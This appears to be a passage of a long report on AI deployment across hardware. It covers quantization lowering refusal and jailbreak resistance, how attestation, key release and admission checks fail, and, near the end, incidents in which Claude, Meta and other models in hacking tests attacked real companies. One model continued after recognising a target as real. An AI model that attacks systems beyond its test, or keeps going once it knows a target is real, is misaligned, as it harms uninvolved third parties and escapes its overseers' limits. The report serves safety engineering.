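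Chips produce different results partly because they add numbers in different orders. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, tested seven matrix multiplications on three NVIDIA chips, the A100, L40S and H100. Even with 32-bit arithmetic, none of the seven gave identical results on all three chips with standard software. The differences were at most about 5 millionths of the size of the output. Cooper and colleagues then wrote software that performs the additions in the same order on every chip, and all seven results matched exactly. The software covers the model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic, but other parts of the model could still produce different results.

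Batch size can change the order in which a single chip adds numbers. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that a server may process the same prompt alongside different numbers of other users' requests, which changes how the chip divides up its sums. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, as quoted in Willison (2025), names this changing load as the main reason hosted models give varying answers at temperature zero.

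In principle, a model could refuse a harmful request when the server is quiet and comply when it is busy. Kadadekar (2026) tested three small models for this in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*. According to an automatic scorer, 0.51% of safety results changed with the batch conditions. But a reviewer examined 63 candidate changes and found that only 17 were real, which lowers the rate to about 0.16%. In a larger study of 15 models in the same paper, 159 changes were from compliance to refusal and 81 were from refusal to compliance. Kadadekar also retested 55 prompts that had seemed sensitive to batching. With standard software, 22 of the results changed, but none changed with software that keeps the order of addition fixed.

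These results are reassuring for most systems, although the models were small and a single reviewer made the corrections. At a rate of 0.16%, a tester would need about 1,900 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one change.

It's debatable whether companies should accept slower software to get identical results on every machine. Cooper and colleagues cite a slowdown of about 20% in matrix multiplication for an earlier method that removes only the effect of batch size. The main benefit of identical results is that any difference between two machines indicates a fault, so testers don't have to decide how much difference is normal. But a company that uses this software only for testing isn't testing what its customers get. Its tests might have missed Anthropic's top-k fault, which depended on the exact operations around it. A company can use the fixed-order software to track down a fault,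 but it should base its approval on tests of the software it will actually run.

### Compressed models and refusals

Compressing a model changes it much more than adding numbers in a different order does. To make a 4-bit copy, software rounds each weight to one of 16 values. Engineers often check only that the copy still answers ordinary questions well.

That check can miss serious damage. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine of them, the quality score fell by less than 2 percentage points or even rose, while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The worst case was a 1-billion-parameter Llama model compressed with a method called GPTQ. Its quality score rose by 8.5 points and its refusal rate fell by 68. The quality score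 measures how closely an answer resembles a reference text, so a harder test of ability might have detected the damage in some of these cases. Another limitation is that AI models did the judging, though all nine cases remained when a second AI judge relabelled 11,470 of the results.

Compression can make a model refuse less, but it doesn't always. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tested 4-bit copies of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. In one test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer to each of 562 harmful requests and let the model continue. According to an AI judge, the original Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content 18.0% of the time and its 4-bit copy 24.2%. By Kaya's own labels, the increase was 19 percentage points, but with a very wide margin of error.

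In another test, the models received 400 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model out of refusing. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of them and its 4-bit copy with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests that were phrased like jailbreaks, so it hadn't become better at recognising harmful requests. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

To find out why, Kaya added random errors of the same size as the rounding errors to the original weights. On average, these barely changed how often the models complied. Reversing the real rounding errors seemed to push behaviour the opposite way, and doubling them made the change larger. So the effect depends on the exact pattern of rounding, and two 4-bit copies of one model can behave differently. Adding half the real rounding error to Llama's weights hardly affected how well the model predicted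 ordinary text, but lowered its rate of complying with jailbreaks by 5.8 percentage points.

This may explain an apparent conflict between the two studies. Kadadekar found that Llama-3.2-3B refused harmful requests 21 percentage points less often after compression with GPTQ, but Kaya's GPTQ copy complied with jailbreaks 5 percentage points less often than the original. The studies used different prompts and made their copies with different software. A result for one 4-bit copy of Llama is therefore weak evidence about another, and a company should record the digest of the file it tested alongside its safety results.

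Kaya recommends 8-bit copies where there is enough memory, because none of them showed a significant change in how often the models complied. That seems a reasonable default, but these copies still need testing, because all the models in these studies were small and there is much less public evidence about compression in the largest commercial models.

### Different hardware in Tesla's cars

Cars and robots can also differ in their sensors and onboard computers. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Software to Enable B-Pillar Blindness Detection* describes a fault in cars with the HW4 onboard computer. These cars use a neural network to detect blocked cameras. From release 2023.32.4, the software didn't schedule this network to run on the cameras in the pillars between the front and rear doors when Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more advanced driving system, was off. The simpler Autosteer system could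 still change lanes, but it couldn't warn the driver about a blocked pillar camera or stop the lane change, as UN rules require.

Tesla says there was no unreasonable risk, because other cameras overlap with the blocked one and their own blindness detection still worked. Even if that's right, the fault shows why it isn't enough to check that a safety model is installed. A test with FSD switched on would have missed the fault. To find it, testers would have had to cover a pillar camera on an HW4 car, switch FSD off and try to change lanes.

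Older cars with HW3 had a different fault, which didn't involve an AI model. According to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Correct Loss of Back Up Camera Feed*, a certain software configuration could leave the rear-view image blank for up to 11 seconds after the car started. Tesla began sending out a fix on 11 April 2026 and knew of no crashes caused by the fault. A test that began with the car already running would have missed the fault, so testers should also start the machine cold and use it immediately.

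In October 2021, Tesla released FSD Beta 10.3, and by the next morning the company had learned that cars were braking for no reason. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's handling of braking bug in public self-driving test raises alarms* reports that Tesla turned off automatic emergency braking while it worked on a fix, apparently without telling the owners. Tesla sent the fix to 11,704 drivers within two days. The report does not attribute the problem to a difference between cars, so the case is better evidence for testing before release than for testing on each kind of hardware.

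### A test procedure

A company can start by listing what its software needs from the machine. For the model that drives the short forklifts, the list might include these entries.

| Assumption | How to check it on a new machine |
|---|---|
| The forklift is 2 metres long | Measure it |
| The camera sends 30 images a second | Count the images while the computer is under full load |
| The motor controller limits speed in turns | Request too much speed on a closed track |
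| The emergency stop works without software | Stop the computer, then press the button |

The developers won't think of every assumption, so they should also look for assumptions in records from the old machine. One useful record is the highest and lowest value of every input. If the wheel-speed reading never went above 40 on the old forklift but can reach 200 on the new one, the engineers should test the software at 200. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board recommended similar checks on the range of every variable. Another is how often each safety device activated. If a speed limiter activates every week, the model is probably relying on it.

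The next step is to run identical prompts on the old and new machines, but keeping the prompts identical can be difficult. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard template for Llama 3.2 adds the current date to the model's instructions. When their tests ran over two calendar days, the change of date alone could make up to 37.6% of prompts appear to give different results on different chips. A tester should fix the date and compare digests of the complete text the model receives on each machine. The test should include short and long prompts and repeat them at the batch sizes that customer traffic will produce, because Anthropic's top-k fault appeared only at some batch sizes.

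The tester should give both machines the same prompt and the same prepared answer, and record the probabilities each machine gives for the next token at every position. Comparing only the final answers is less informative, because one harmless change of word can alter everything after it. Using 200 prompts with 100-token answers yields 20,000 comparisons. The tester should look at the largest differences as well as the average, because if one token's probability falls from 90% to zero, the average changes by less than 0.01 percentage points.

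This comparison can still miss a fault in the step that chooses a token after the model calculates the probabilities. A simple check is to run the system at temperature zero and confirm that it always chooses the token with the highest probability, apart from near-ties. Some runs should have the extra logging switched off, because the fault at Anthropic could disappear when debugging tools were on.

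Safety tests should use the exact compressed file that the company will ship, with its normal filters and instructions. They should also run once without the filters, which could hide damage to the model. Testers should give the original and the compressed copy the same harmful prompts, along with some harmless prompts that sound suspicious, to check whether the copy refuses too much.

The tester then counts the changes in each direction. Suppose that out of 500 harmful prompts, the copy complies with 20 that the original refused and refuses 15 that the original complied with. The net change is 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance. If the counts are 40 and 5, the net change is 7 points, which is very unlikely to be chance. Counting only total changes would make these two results look similar, at 35 and 45. Kaya found that even 8-bit copies changed the judge's verdict on 3 to 10%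 of prompts, with almost no net effect.

A test with more prompts can detect smaller changes. If verdicts change on 10% of prompts, a test with 400 prompts measures the net change to within about 3 percentage points, and one with 2,000 prompts to within about 1.4.

The company should set its limits before it sees the test results, or it will be tempted to excuse bad results. These example limits, which are invented, would suit a refunds agent moving to a new kind of chip.

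| Test | Limit |
|---|---|
| Choosing a token that isn't the likeliest, at temperature zero | None in 20,000, apart from near-ties |
| Average change in the likeliest token's probability | 0.5 percentage points |
| Largest change in any token's probability | 20 percentage points, then a person investigates |
| Net increase in compliance with harmful requests | Under 2 percentage points, including the margin of error |
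| Refunds above the $100 limit | None in 1,000 attempts |

The right figures depend on how much results vary when nothing is wrong, which the company can measure by running the original model several times at different batch sizes. The company could skip most of these tests for a tool that suggests words in emails. For a robot, it should add tests on the real machine, even if it can't control some conditions as precisely as in a simulator. It should list a hardware class as permitted in the release manifest only if that class has passed.

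Engineers also need to decide when to repeat the tests. A new compiler, driver or compressed copy can change a model's behaviour without changing the original weights. Anthropic's routing fault grew much worse after a routine load-balancing change. Repeating every test after each small change would cost too much. A company could run a few hundred prompts on every server group after any change, and run the full set only for new chips, new compression or new token-selection software.

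## Blocking a model from starting on an unapproved machine

A model that passes its tests on class B hardware gets the line `permitted_hardware: class B` in its release manifest, but the line only prevents the model from starting on other hardware if a program compares it with the machine and refuses to start the model when they don't match. Engineers can put this check in the software that assigns programs to machines, in a service that holds the key to an encrypted model, or in the machinery the model controls. They can also verify a signature on the model's files, but people can easily misunderstand what that proves.

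### Signed model files

A digital signature ties a file to whoever approved it. The signer creates the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file hasn't changed since. Because a model usually consists of several files, OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source security, has a format called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) that lists every file with its digest and puts one signature on the whole list. Verification fails if someone replaces the tokenizer, even if the weights stay the same.

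NVIDIA says it already uses this format to sign each version of its models. HiddenLayer, a security company that worked on the project, reports that Google's model-sharing site, Kaggle, is adopting it too.

A valid signature shows who signed a model's files and that the files are intact. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the command for verifying a model. The user supplies the model's folder, the signature, the expected signer's identity and the login provider that confirms that identity. None of these inputs describes the machine, so a class B model that passes on a class B server will also pass on a class C server or a receptionist's PC.

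A valid signature doesn't show that a model's version is current. Version 5 of the refunds agent still has a valid signature even if it has a fault that version 7 fixed. So the software that loads models also needs a list of the digests the company currently approves.

A company can sign the whole release manifest, so that any change to `permitted_hardware` breaks the signature. A program still has to detect what class of machine it is running on. OMS has an optional section for extra fields, which could hold the permitted hardware, but OpenSSF says support for that section is still to come.

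### Rules in the cluster software

Kubernetes examines each request to run a program before accepting it, a step called admission control. A company can write a rule that rejects any model whose digest isn't on the approved list, or any request that doesn't specify a hardware class. Such rules check the request but not the machine, which Kubernetes normally chooses afterwards.

The rule itself can break, for example because it contains a typo or depends on a service that is down. Kubernetes's `failurePolicy` setting determines whether the request is then rejected (`Fail`) or let through (`Ignore`). The default is `Fail`, but add-on software can set its own checks to `Ignore`. According to KEDA's *Admission webhooks*, version 2.12 of KEDA, a tool that adds and removes copies of programs as demand changes, did this by default, so requests went through unchecked when the checking service was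 unavailable.

Another setting controls what happens when the rule works and the request breaks it. An engineer might set this to "warn" while trying out a new rule, to avoid blocking anybody's work. If nobody changes the setting afterwards, the rule will never reject anything.

Kubernetes chooses a machine by its labels, using rules called affinity. Administrators can also put a taint on a machine, which keeps programs off it unless they have a matching toleration. Kubernetes' *Assigning Pods to Nodes* and *Taints and Tolerations* describe several gaps in these settings.

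| Setting | What it does | How a model can still end up on the wrong machine |
|---|---|---|
| Required affinity | Allows only machines with the right label | The label is wrong, or somebody corrects it after the model has started |
| Preferred affinity | Tries machines with the right label first | No matching machine is free |
| `NoSchedule` taint | Keeps new programs off the machine unless they have a toleration | Somebody assigns the model to the machine by name |
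| `NoExecute` taint | Also removes programs that are already running | The machine has lost contact with the cluster |

Preferred affinity is a poor choice for a safety rule because it can fail when the company is busy. Kubernetes puts every class B model on a class B machine while there is room, but when those machines are full, as on the day before Christmas, it will put the next copy on a class C machine.

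A toleration allows a model onto a tainted machine but doesn't restrict it to tainted machines. If a company taints its ten secure servers and gives a risky agent the toleration, the agent can run on those ten or on any untainted machine in the cluster. To keep the agent on the secure servers, the company also needs to use required affinity.

All these rules depend on accurate labels. The values of Kubernetes' standard labels vary between cloud providers and may be unreliable, according to its documentation. Kubernetes can prevent machines from changing some of their own labels, so a hacked machine can't use those labels to pass as an approved one, but this doesn't help if an administrator enters the wrong label.

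In the invented fleet, the company releases a version of the model for each hardware class, and the 20 mislabelled machines receive the wrong one. A start-up check that compares the manifest with the inventory's label finds "B" in both places and passes all 20. Running this check more often or on more machines would not catch the error. A check that reads the chip's own identifier can detect a class C chip and block the class B model. It stops all 20 if every class has a different chip, but just 12 if the other 8 differ only in something the identifier doesn't indicate, such as the length of a forklift.

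### Evidence from the hardware

A short program that reads the chip's identifier may be enough to prevent accidental starts, since nobody is trying to fool it. But engineers can easily write a check that seems to read the hardware when it actually reads a configuration file, and anyone who clones the server will copy that file too.

Attestation avoids this because the evidence is signed with a key that is built into the hardware and isn't copied along with the configuration. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes the general process. It is an informational document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, not an official standard. A machine produces evidence about itself, a verifier evaluates the evidence, and a "relying party" uses the result to decide whether to cooperate with the machine. In one example, a manufacturer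 releases a machine-learning model, or the key to one, only to customers' devices that pass.

The evidence covers software as well as hardware. Code in read-only memory computes a digest of the next program before starting it, that program does the same for the operating system, and so on. Each program records the next one's digest before starting it, so an altered program can't hide its own alteration.

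Evidence that a machine is genuine and running the expected software doesn't prove that it is the right machine. Birkholz and colleagues explain that a verifier usually trusts a manufacturer, and so accepts any of that manufacturer's devices in the right state. The hotel chain's test server would therefore pass if it had the same chips and software as the production server. A verifier can instead hold the keys of specific machines and reject all others.

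A list of specific machines is much stricter, but the list itself can be wrong. If engineers generate the list for class B from the faulty inventory, it will include the 5 wrong machines among those 500, and each will pass the cryptographic check. It's better to build the list when machines are installed, by reading each machine's hardware and having a technician confirm its role and location before adding its key.

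### One key release, step by step

Attestation checks a machine but doesn't block a model from starting on it. A company can enforce the result by encrypting the model's weights and keeping the key in a separate service that releases it only to machines that pass. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a model encrypted this way as "inert" until it reaches a machine that passes attestation. If a release tool copies the model to the wrong server, that server can't decrypt the weights or run the model.

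NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, part of a guide updated in June 2026, divides the process into 12 steps. For the refunds agent, they amount to the following.

1. Engineers encrypt the weights, give the key to the key service and register reference values, which are the measurements that an approved machine should produce. They can take these from the release manifest. If they forget to register a new version of the serving software, the right machines will fail at step 4. If they register the wrong value, a wrong machine may pass.
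2. Kubernetes assigns the agent to a machine, which starts a confidential virtual machine, a closed-off environment whose memory the processor encrypts. The machine measures the software as it loads. If the request lacks the setting for this environment, the launch fails.
3. The agent's environment requests the key. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number for a single use, and the hardware signs evidence that includes the nonce and the measurements. If the machine sends evidence from last week, the nonce won't match and the verifier will reject it.
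4. The verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the measurements with the reference values. If somebody has changed the serving software, its digest won't match. A class C machine that the inventory lists as class B also fails here, provided the reference values specify the chip.
5. The key service applies its own policy. It refuses if the company has disabled the key, and if the service is down, no key arrives. Otherwise it sends the key in a form that only this environment can open. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper, the signed evidence contains a temporary public key for this purpose.
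6. The environment decrypts the weights in protected memory and the agent starts taking requests.

NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* requires the model to stay locked if any of these steps fails, and asks for an error that identifies the cause. The engineer on duty needs this to tell a wrong machine from an expired certificate, because the two problems have opposite remedies.

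The standard arrangement protects better against theft than against misplacement. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* aims to keep the weights from people with privileged access to the machines, but it relies on the operator for "correct scheduling mechanics". Choosing the wrong machine is a scheduling error. If the operator assigns the refunds agent to a test server with approved chips and software, the evidence will be valid and the key service may well release the key. To prevent this, the company has to list individual machines in its policy or use different keys for test and production releases.

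Evidence can also leave out the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that one loading program can serve many models, so a correct measurement of the loader doesn't show which model it has loaded. Giving each release its own key helps, because a machine with only the key for version 7 can't decrypt version 5. Bednar's *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* describes an audit of a live service whose measurements covered neither the weights nor the serving software. The service also recorded the result of one check but continued when the check failed.

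Whoever controls the key service's policy can undo these protections. Pattern Labs and Anthropic worry about an intruder who takes over an administrator's account and grants himself access with a simple edit. An engineer trying to end an outage could make a similar edit, changing "these 500 machines" to "any machine", and forget to change it back.

Attested key release is available but still new. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* list support for its B200 and RTX Pro 6000 chips, while support for Red Hat's OpenShift, a commercial version of Kubernetes, is only a preview. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a product that instead uses attestation to let customers check the environment before they send it data. When Anthropic announced the paper with Pattern Labs, it said it was "researching and building" such technology. There appears to be no public statement that Claude's weights now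 depend on it.

### Permission that expires

Disabling a key prevents the next start but doesn't stop a copy that is already running. Kubernetes can't always stop that copy either, because a command to delete a program can't reach a machine that has lost contact with the cluster. Kubernetes warns that the program may continue to run in that case.

Permission with a time limit can stop a misplaced model even if the stop command never reaches its machine. The machine gets permission to run the model for, say, one hour, and must pass the check again to get another. If it can't, it shuts the model down automatically. Suppose the company withdraws its approval of the misplaced refunds agent on Friday evening, but the stop command never arrives. The agent loses at most another $1,000 before its hour is up, instead of $48,000 by Sunday evening.

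Birkholz and colleagues describe the closest published design, a hardware watchdog. This is a timer in a protected part of the machine that forces a reboot unless it regularly receives fresh proof that the machine is healthy. They propose using it against malware that blocks updates. The same timer could stop a model loaded onto the wrong machine, but there seems to be no public account of an AI company using one for that.

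A time limit helps only if something has changed since the last check. A machine that passes at 9:00 because the inventory mislabels it will pass again at 10:00 and every hour after that until somebody corrects the record.

Short limits also make the company more dependent on the service that renews them. If machines renew only when their hour runs out, a 20-minute outage of the service will stop about a third of them. Renewing with half an hour left is worth the extra traffic, because the same outage would then stop none.

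### Off until two people switch it on

For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when somebody needs to load the model. They propose this to make theft harder, but it would also keep a server that restarts overnight from loading the wrong model.

If a person must approve each start, even the right model can't restart unattended overnight. That is tolerable for a hacking agent that a security team uses on Tuesday afternoons, but not for a chatbot with customers in every time zone. For agents, a useful compromise is to load the model automatically but keep its tools and credentials off until a person activates them. A misplaced copy could then write text but couldn't issue refunds.

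Requiring approval from two people makes it less likely that one tired engineer activates the wrong system. The manifest for the refunds agent already lists two engineers under `approved_by`, but they approved only the release and may never have seen the list of machines. Approval to start should cover a particular release on particular machines, and the software should reject a second approval from the same account.

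A second engineer who checks the same dashboard as the first can be misled by it too. The second engineer should instead check what the machine itself reports, such as its chip, its network and the databases it can reach.

People also stop reading carefully when they approve things all day. If a second engineer spent five minutes approving each of a company's 1,000 releases a year, the work would take about 83 hours, and the engineer would probably only glance at the last few hundred. Approving only the 30 riskiest would take two and a half hours. There seem to be no published figures on how often such approvals have kept AI companies from starting a model on the wrong machine, so the case for them rests mostly on common sense.

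### Interlocks on robots and vehicles

An interlock physically prevents a machine from doing something unless a condition holds. For example, a guard switch can cut power to a robot arm whenever someone opens the gate around it, whichever model is controlling the arm. Interlocks are especially useful against misplaced models because engineers don't have to predict which model will be loaded.

An interlock can also check that the model matches the machine. In the warehouse, long and short forklifts carry the same computer, so attesting the computer doesn't distinguish them. The manufacturer could wire a different code into each type of frame and have the motor controller read it. The controller would release the brakes only if the model's manifest listed the same code. A technician could still wire the wrong code into a frame, but if the code is right, a later inventory error wouldn't let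 the wrong model move the forklift.

Birkholz and colleagues describe a more elaborate version for power grids, traffic control and chemical plants, in which the equipment accepts commands only from a device or program that has passed attestation. They present this as a use case and don't report any installations.

An interlock checks only its own condition. A speed limiter will prevent a forklift from tipping over in a turn, but it won't stop the wrong model from delivering pallets to the wrong bay. An interlock also has to work without the software it guards against, unlike the software checks that replaced some hardware interlocks on the Therac-25.

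### The A400M crash near Seville

Even a good check can come too late. On 9 May 2015, an Airbus A400M military transport plane crashed near Seville minutes into a test flight, killing four of its six crew, though no AI model was involved. According to a copy of a BBC article, each of the plane's four engines had its own control computer. The Irish Times' *Spain plane crash may have been due to missing data* reports that these computers can't work without torque calibration parameters, which are different for every engine. Investigators suspected that somebody had accidentally wiped this data from three engines while installing software at Airbus.

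Tech Monitor quotes an Airbus statement that engines 1, 2 and 3 stopped responding normally to the crew's power controls after lift-off, while engine 4 still responded. DW's *Did computer bug cause A400M crash?* (2015) reports that the flight recorders indicated a quality problem in final assembly and no structural fault. The Spanish military's report is confidential, but Reuters' *Airbus knew of software vulnerability before A400M crash* cites extracts from it and people familiar with its findings to confirm that the missing data disabled the engines.

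The crew could have learned of the problem only once they were flying. A forum thread, *Missing calibration parameters on 3 engines, detected after getting airborne*, quotes a Reuters report about a safety document that put the first warning at 400 feet (about 120 metres). Computing's *Airbus knew of software problems that caused fatal A400M plane crash* reports that the engine makers had told Airbus and Europe's aviation safety agency in October 2014 that a software fault could disable the engines, possibly without first warning the crew.

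The plane apparently had a warning for missing data, but it came too late for the crew to call off the takeoff. If the warning had come on the ground, the test flight would have been cancelled. A check before engine start could have confirmed that each computer held data for its own engine, and kept the engine off if it didn't. A signature on the software package probably wouldn't have helped, because the package could be intact while the data for a particular engine was missing.

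A robotic forklift has similar data, such as the exact position and angle of its camera. If an installation erases this data and the software uses default values instead, the forklift will misjudge distances. It should stay in its charging bay until somebody restores the data.

Refusing to run a model is much more dangerous once a machine is moving. A web server can usually shut down when its permission to run a model expires, but cutting a forklift's power halfway up a ramp might drop the load or let the forklift roll backwards. The forklift's computer should complete as many checks as possible while the forklift is parked. If permission expires while it is moving, the forklift should slow down and stop somewhere safe.

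### What refusals cost

Every check will sometimes refuse an approved machine. If each of the invented fleet's 2,000 machines starts a model once a week, the fleet makes 104,000 starts a year, and a check that wrongly refuses 1 in 1,000 will cause 104 false refusals. If only one start that year is on an unapproved machine, more than 99% of refusals will be false alarms, and engineers will learn to override them without looking. A more accurate check therefore also makes engineers more likely to take the real refusal seriously.

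Isolated false refusals do little harm, since other servers can take the work. The harm is much greater when every machine fails the check for the same reason. Updating the firmware on all 2,000 machines changes a measurement on each one, and none will get a key until somebody registers the new value. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* requires a review of the new measurement before key release resumes. The company should do this review before installing the firmware, and accept both the old and new values until the update is finished.

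An expired certificate also affects every machine at once. NVIDIA's acceptance tests require the check to fail if the certificates behind the evidence have expired. A machine that is already running may carry on, so the company might discover the problem only when a power cut forces hundreds of machines to restart and none of them can. There appears to be no public report of an expired attestation certificate taking down an AI service. An alarm a month before the expiry date would prevent most such outages and cost almost nothing.

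The key service can fail too. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for about nine hours a year. Two copies that fail independently would both be down for about half a minute a year, but copies that share a certificate or a configuration file can fail together. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* leaves the operator to arrange a backup. Chainguard's *Are Kubernetes Validating Admission Policies the end of admission controllers?* recommends running simple admission rules inside Kubernetes itself, because an external checking service can block every deployment if it goes down.

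There's a reasonable argument for letting models start while a check is down. In the invented fleet, if one start a year is wrong and costs $48,000, an hour without the check has an expected cost of less than $6. Refusing the 12 or so starts in an average hour could easily cost more. For an agent that could do $50 million of damage, the same calculation gives nearly $6,000 an hour, and failing closed, which means refusing starts while the check is down, starts to look like the less expensive choice.

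This calculation assumes that wrong starts are no more likely than usual while the check is down. That is doubtful, because one bad configuration change can break the check and misdirect a release at the same time. While the check is down, a company should allow starts only for models that could do little harm anywhere in the fleet, such as one that suggests words in emails.

Emergency overrides need a similar limit. NVIDIA's procedure lets operators restart, move or replace a program to restore service, but they cannot use the override to release keys. An engineer can therefore try another machine quickly, but that machine must still pass verification to receive the keys. This is a good rule for agents with dangerous abilities. However, a fault in the verifier can keep a service down until somebody repairs it, so the company needs an engineer on call who can do that.

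A company can find out whether its checks fail closed only by trying to break them. NVIDIA's template calls for tests with an altered software image, an AI chip in the wrong mode and expired certificates, all of which must end in refusal. To cover accidents, the company should add a test in which the only thing wrong is that the server belongs to the test team.

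## Keeping test agents off live systems

An agent can pass every start-up check on the machine its engineers chose and still do damage on another one. Companies try out new agents in test environments, machines with made-up data where mistakes shouldn't matter. But if a test environment has a live internet connection, a real password or the address of a production system, the agent's mistakes can affect customers or strangers.

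### How live connections get into a test

Engineers often build a test environment by copying the production one, because a realistic copy makes a better test. The copy includes production addresses and passwords, which somebody has to replace. The hotel chain's booking agent had the live database's address, and it must also have had a password that worked there. If its password had worked only in the test environment, its first practice cancellation would have failed with an error, and an engineer would have found the wrong address.

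Suppose 1 in 100 copied configurations keeps a live address and 1 in 100 keeps a live password. If these mistakes were independent, 1 in 10,000 would keep both. But people often copy the address and the password from the same file, so the figure could be close to 1 in 100. A separate system that issues new passwords for each test would lower it.

An ordinary test script uses only the password its author gave it, but an agent that gets stuck may look for another one. In the personal blog post *Nerfed Claude*, epheria writes that the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database had found an access token (a password for programs) for Railway, a hosting service. epheria also mentions an agent from the coding platform Replit that deleted a production database in July 2025 during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. The post gives each case a single line, so it's weak evidence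 for the details, but keeping live credentials off any machine where an agent is being tested is easy enough to do anyway.

A test agent can do more damage with an open internet connection than with a leftover password, because the password usually gives it access to one company's systems, while the connection lets it reach badly protected systems anywhere in the world.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

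Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can hack. In a common exercise called capture the flag, the model must break into a practice machine and find hidden text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models working on such exercises gained access to real organisations' systems. All three involved test environments from the testing firm Irregular, and its chief executive blamed a set-up mistake.

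Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but machines in the exercises were connected to the internet. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the open connection until its review in July. In OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, by contrast, the agents broke out of an isolated environment themselves.

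In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, which had happened in January 2026. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* confirms that Irregular built all four exercises.

| Model | Runs | Consequence outside the test | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Downloaded a company's user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
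| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems, and got into a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | 1 | Compromised one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Gained administrator access to a stranger's machine and saw one person's details | Treated the machine as part of the exercise |

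The models had their usual safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds before release. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day and had found three incidents by the next. The two organisations it initially reached hadn't noticed anything. Models had been getting into real systems for about six months, counting from the January incident, before anyone at Anthropic or Irregular found out.

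### One run in 47,000

There were three incidents in the 141,006 runs covered by Anthropic's July review, or one per 47,002 runs. One incident consisted of four runs against the same company, so six runs were involved in total, or 1 in 23,501.

At the lower rate of 1 in 47,002 runs, a developer that did one run a day would wait an average of 129 years for an incident. But Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that testing a model before release typically takes thousands of runs or more. The table shows the effect of this rate at different volumes, assuming every run has the same independent chance of going wrong.

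| Runs | Expected incidents | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 19% |
| 141,006 | 3 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 21 | Almost certain |

The rate is only a rough guide because it is based on just three incidents, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 230,000. It also depends heavily on which runs a company counts. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Four incidents in 481 million is 1 in 120 million, but many of those transcripts came from other kinds of work, so that figure is a poor measure of the danger of a hacking test with an open connection. The rate among runs of the affected exercises would be more useful, but Anthropic doesn't give it. For example, if the exercise that led Opus 4.7 to a real company had run 400 times, 1 run in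 100 would have attacked that company.

The harm was rare, but the open connection was apparently there every time those exercises ran, so it was much easier to find than the harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts after the fact. A random tenth of the 141,006 runs would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six harmful ones, and the reviewer would still have had to recognise it. Trying to open an outside connection from inside the exercise could have revealed the fault before the first run.

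Searching afterwards can also miss cases. Anthropic's July search overlooked a set of transcripts, so it found the fourth incident only in August, when staff came across them while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Audi had missed its 19 cars in much the same way.

### Irregular, Meta and Google

Irregular's account concentrates on the exercise in which its engineers invented a medium-sized company for the model to attack, and the company's name matched a little-known real domain. Irregular normally checks that such names don't belong to anyone, but the check missed this one. The instructions gave the model the company's name and the practice target's internal addresses. The model stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs, but in a handful it targeted the real company instead, which it could do because internet access was on.

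According to Anthropic, the models in those runs and the internal research model had been struggling to reach their practice targets. Opus 4.6 had accidentally broken its target by giving it a duplicate network address. In three of the four incidents, then, the model looked elsewhere after its intended task had become difficult or impossible. SC Media reports that Opus 4.6 first tried eight times to quit, but had no way to end the run.

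Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. According to ComplexDiscovery, Meta has confirmed that its evaluator's misconfiguration gave its model Muse Spark 1.1 internet access and that the model exploited a weakness at a company Meta hasn't named. The Information also reports that the model altered that company's internal systems, which Meta hasn't confirmed.

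Much less is public about the incident Google disclosed. Irregular doesn't name its customers in its account, but it says all the disclosures after Anthropic's refer to the same underlying issue, which would make Google's case another open connection.

Irregular also says the issue came from a single exercise, whereas Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different one. Irregular may be describing only the incident with the company name, which it says affected several customers. The difference matters for the repair because changing the name fixes only that exercise, and any other exercise with an open connection could still be affected.

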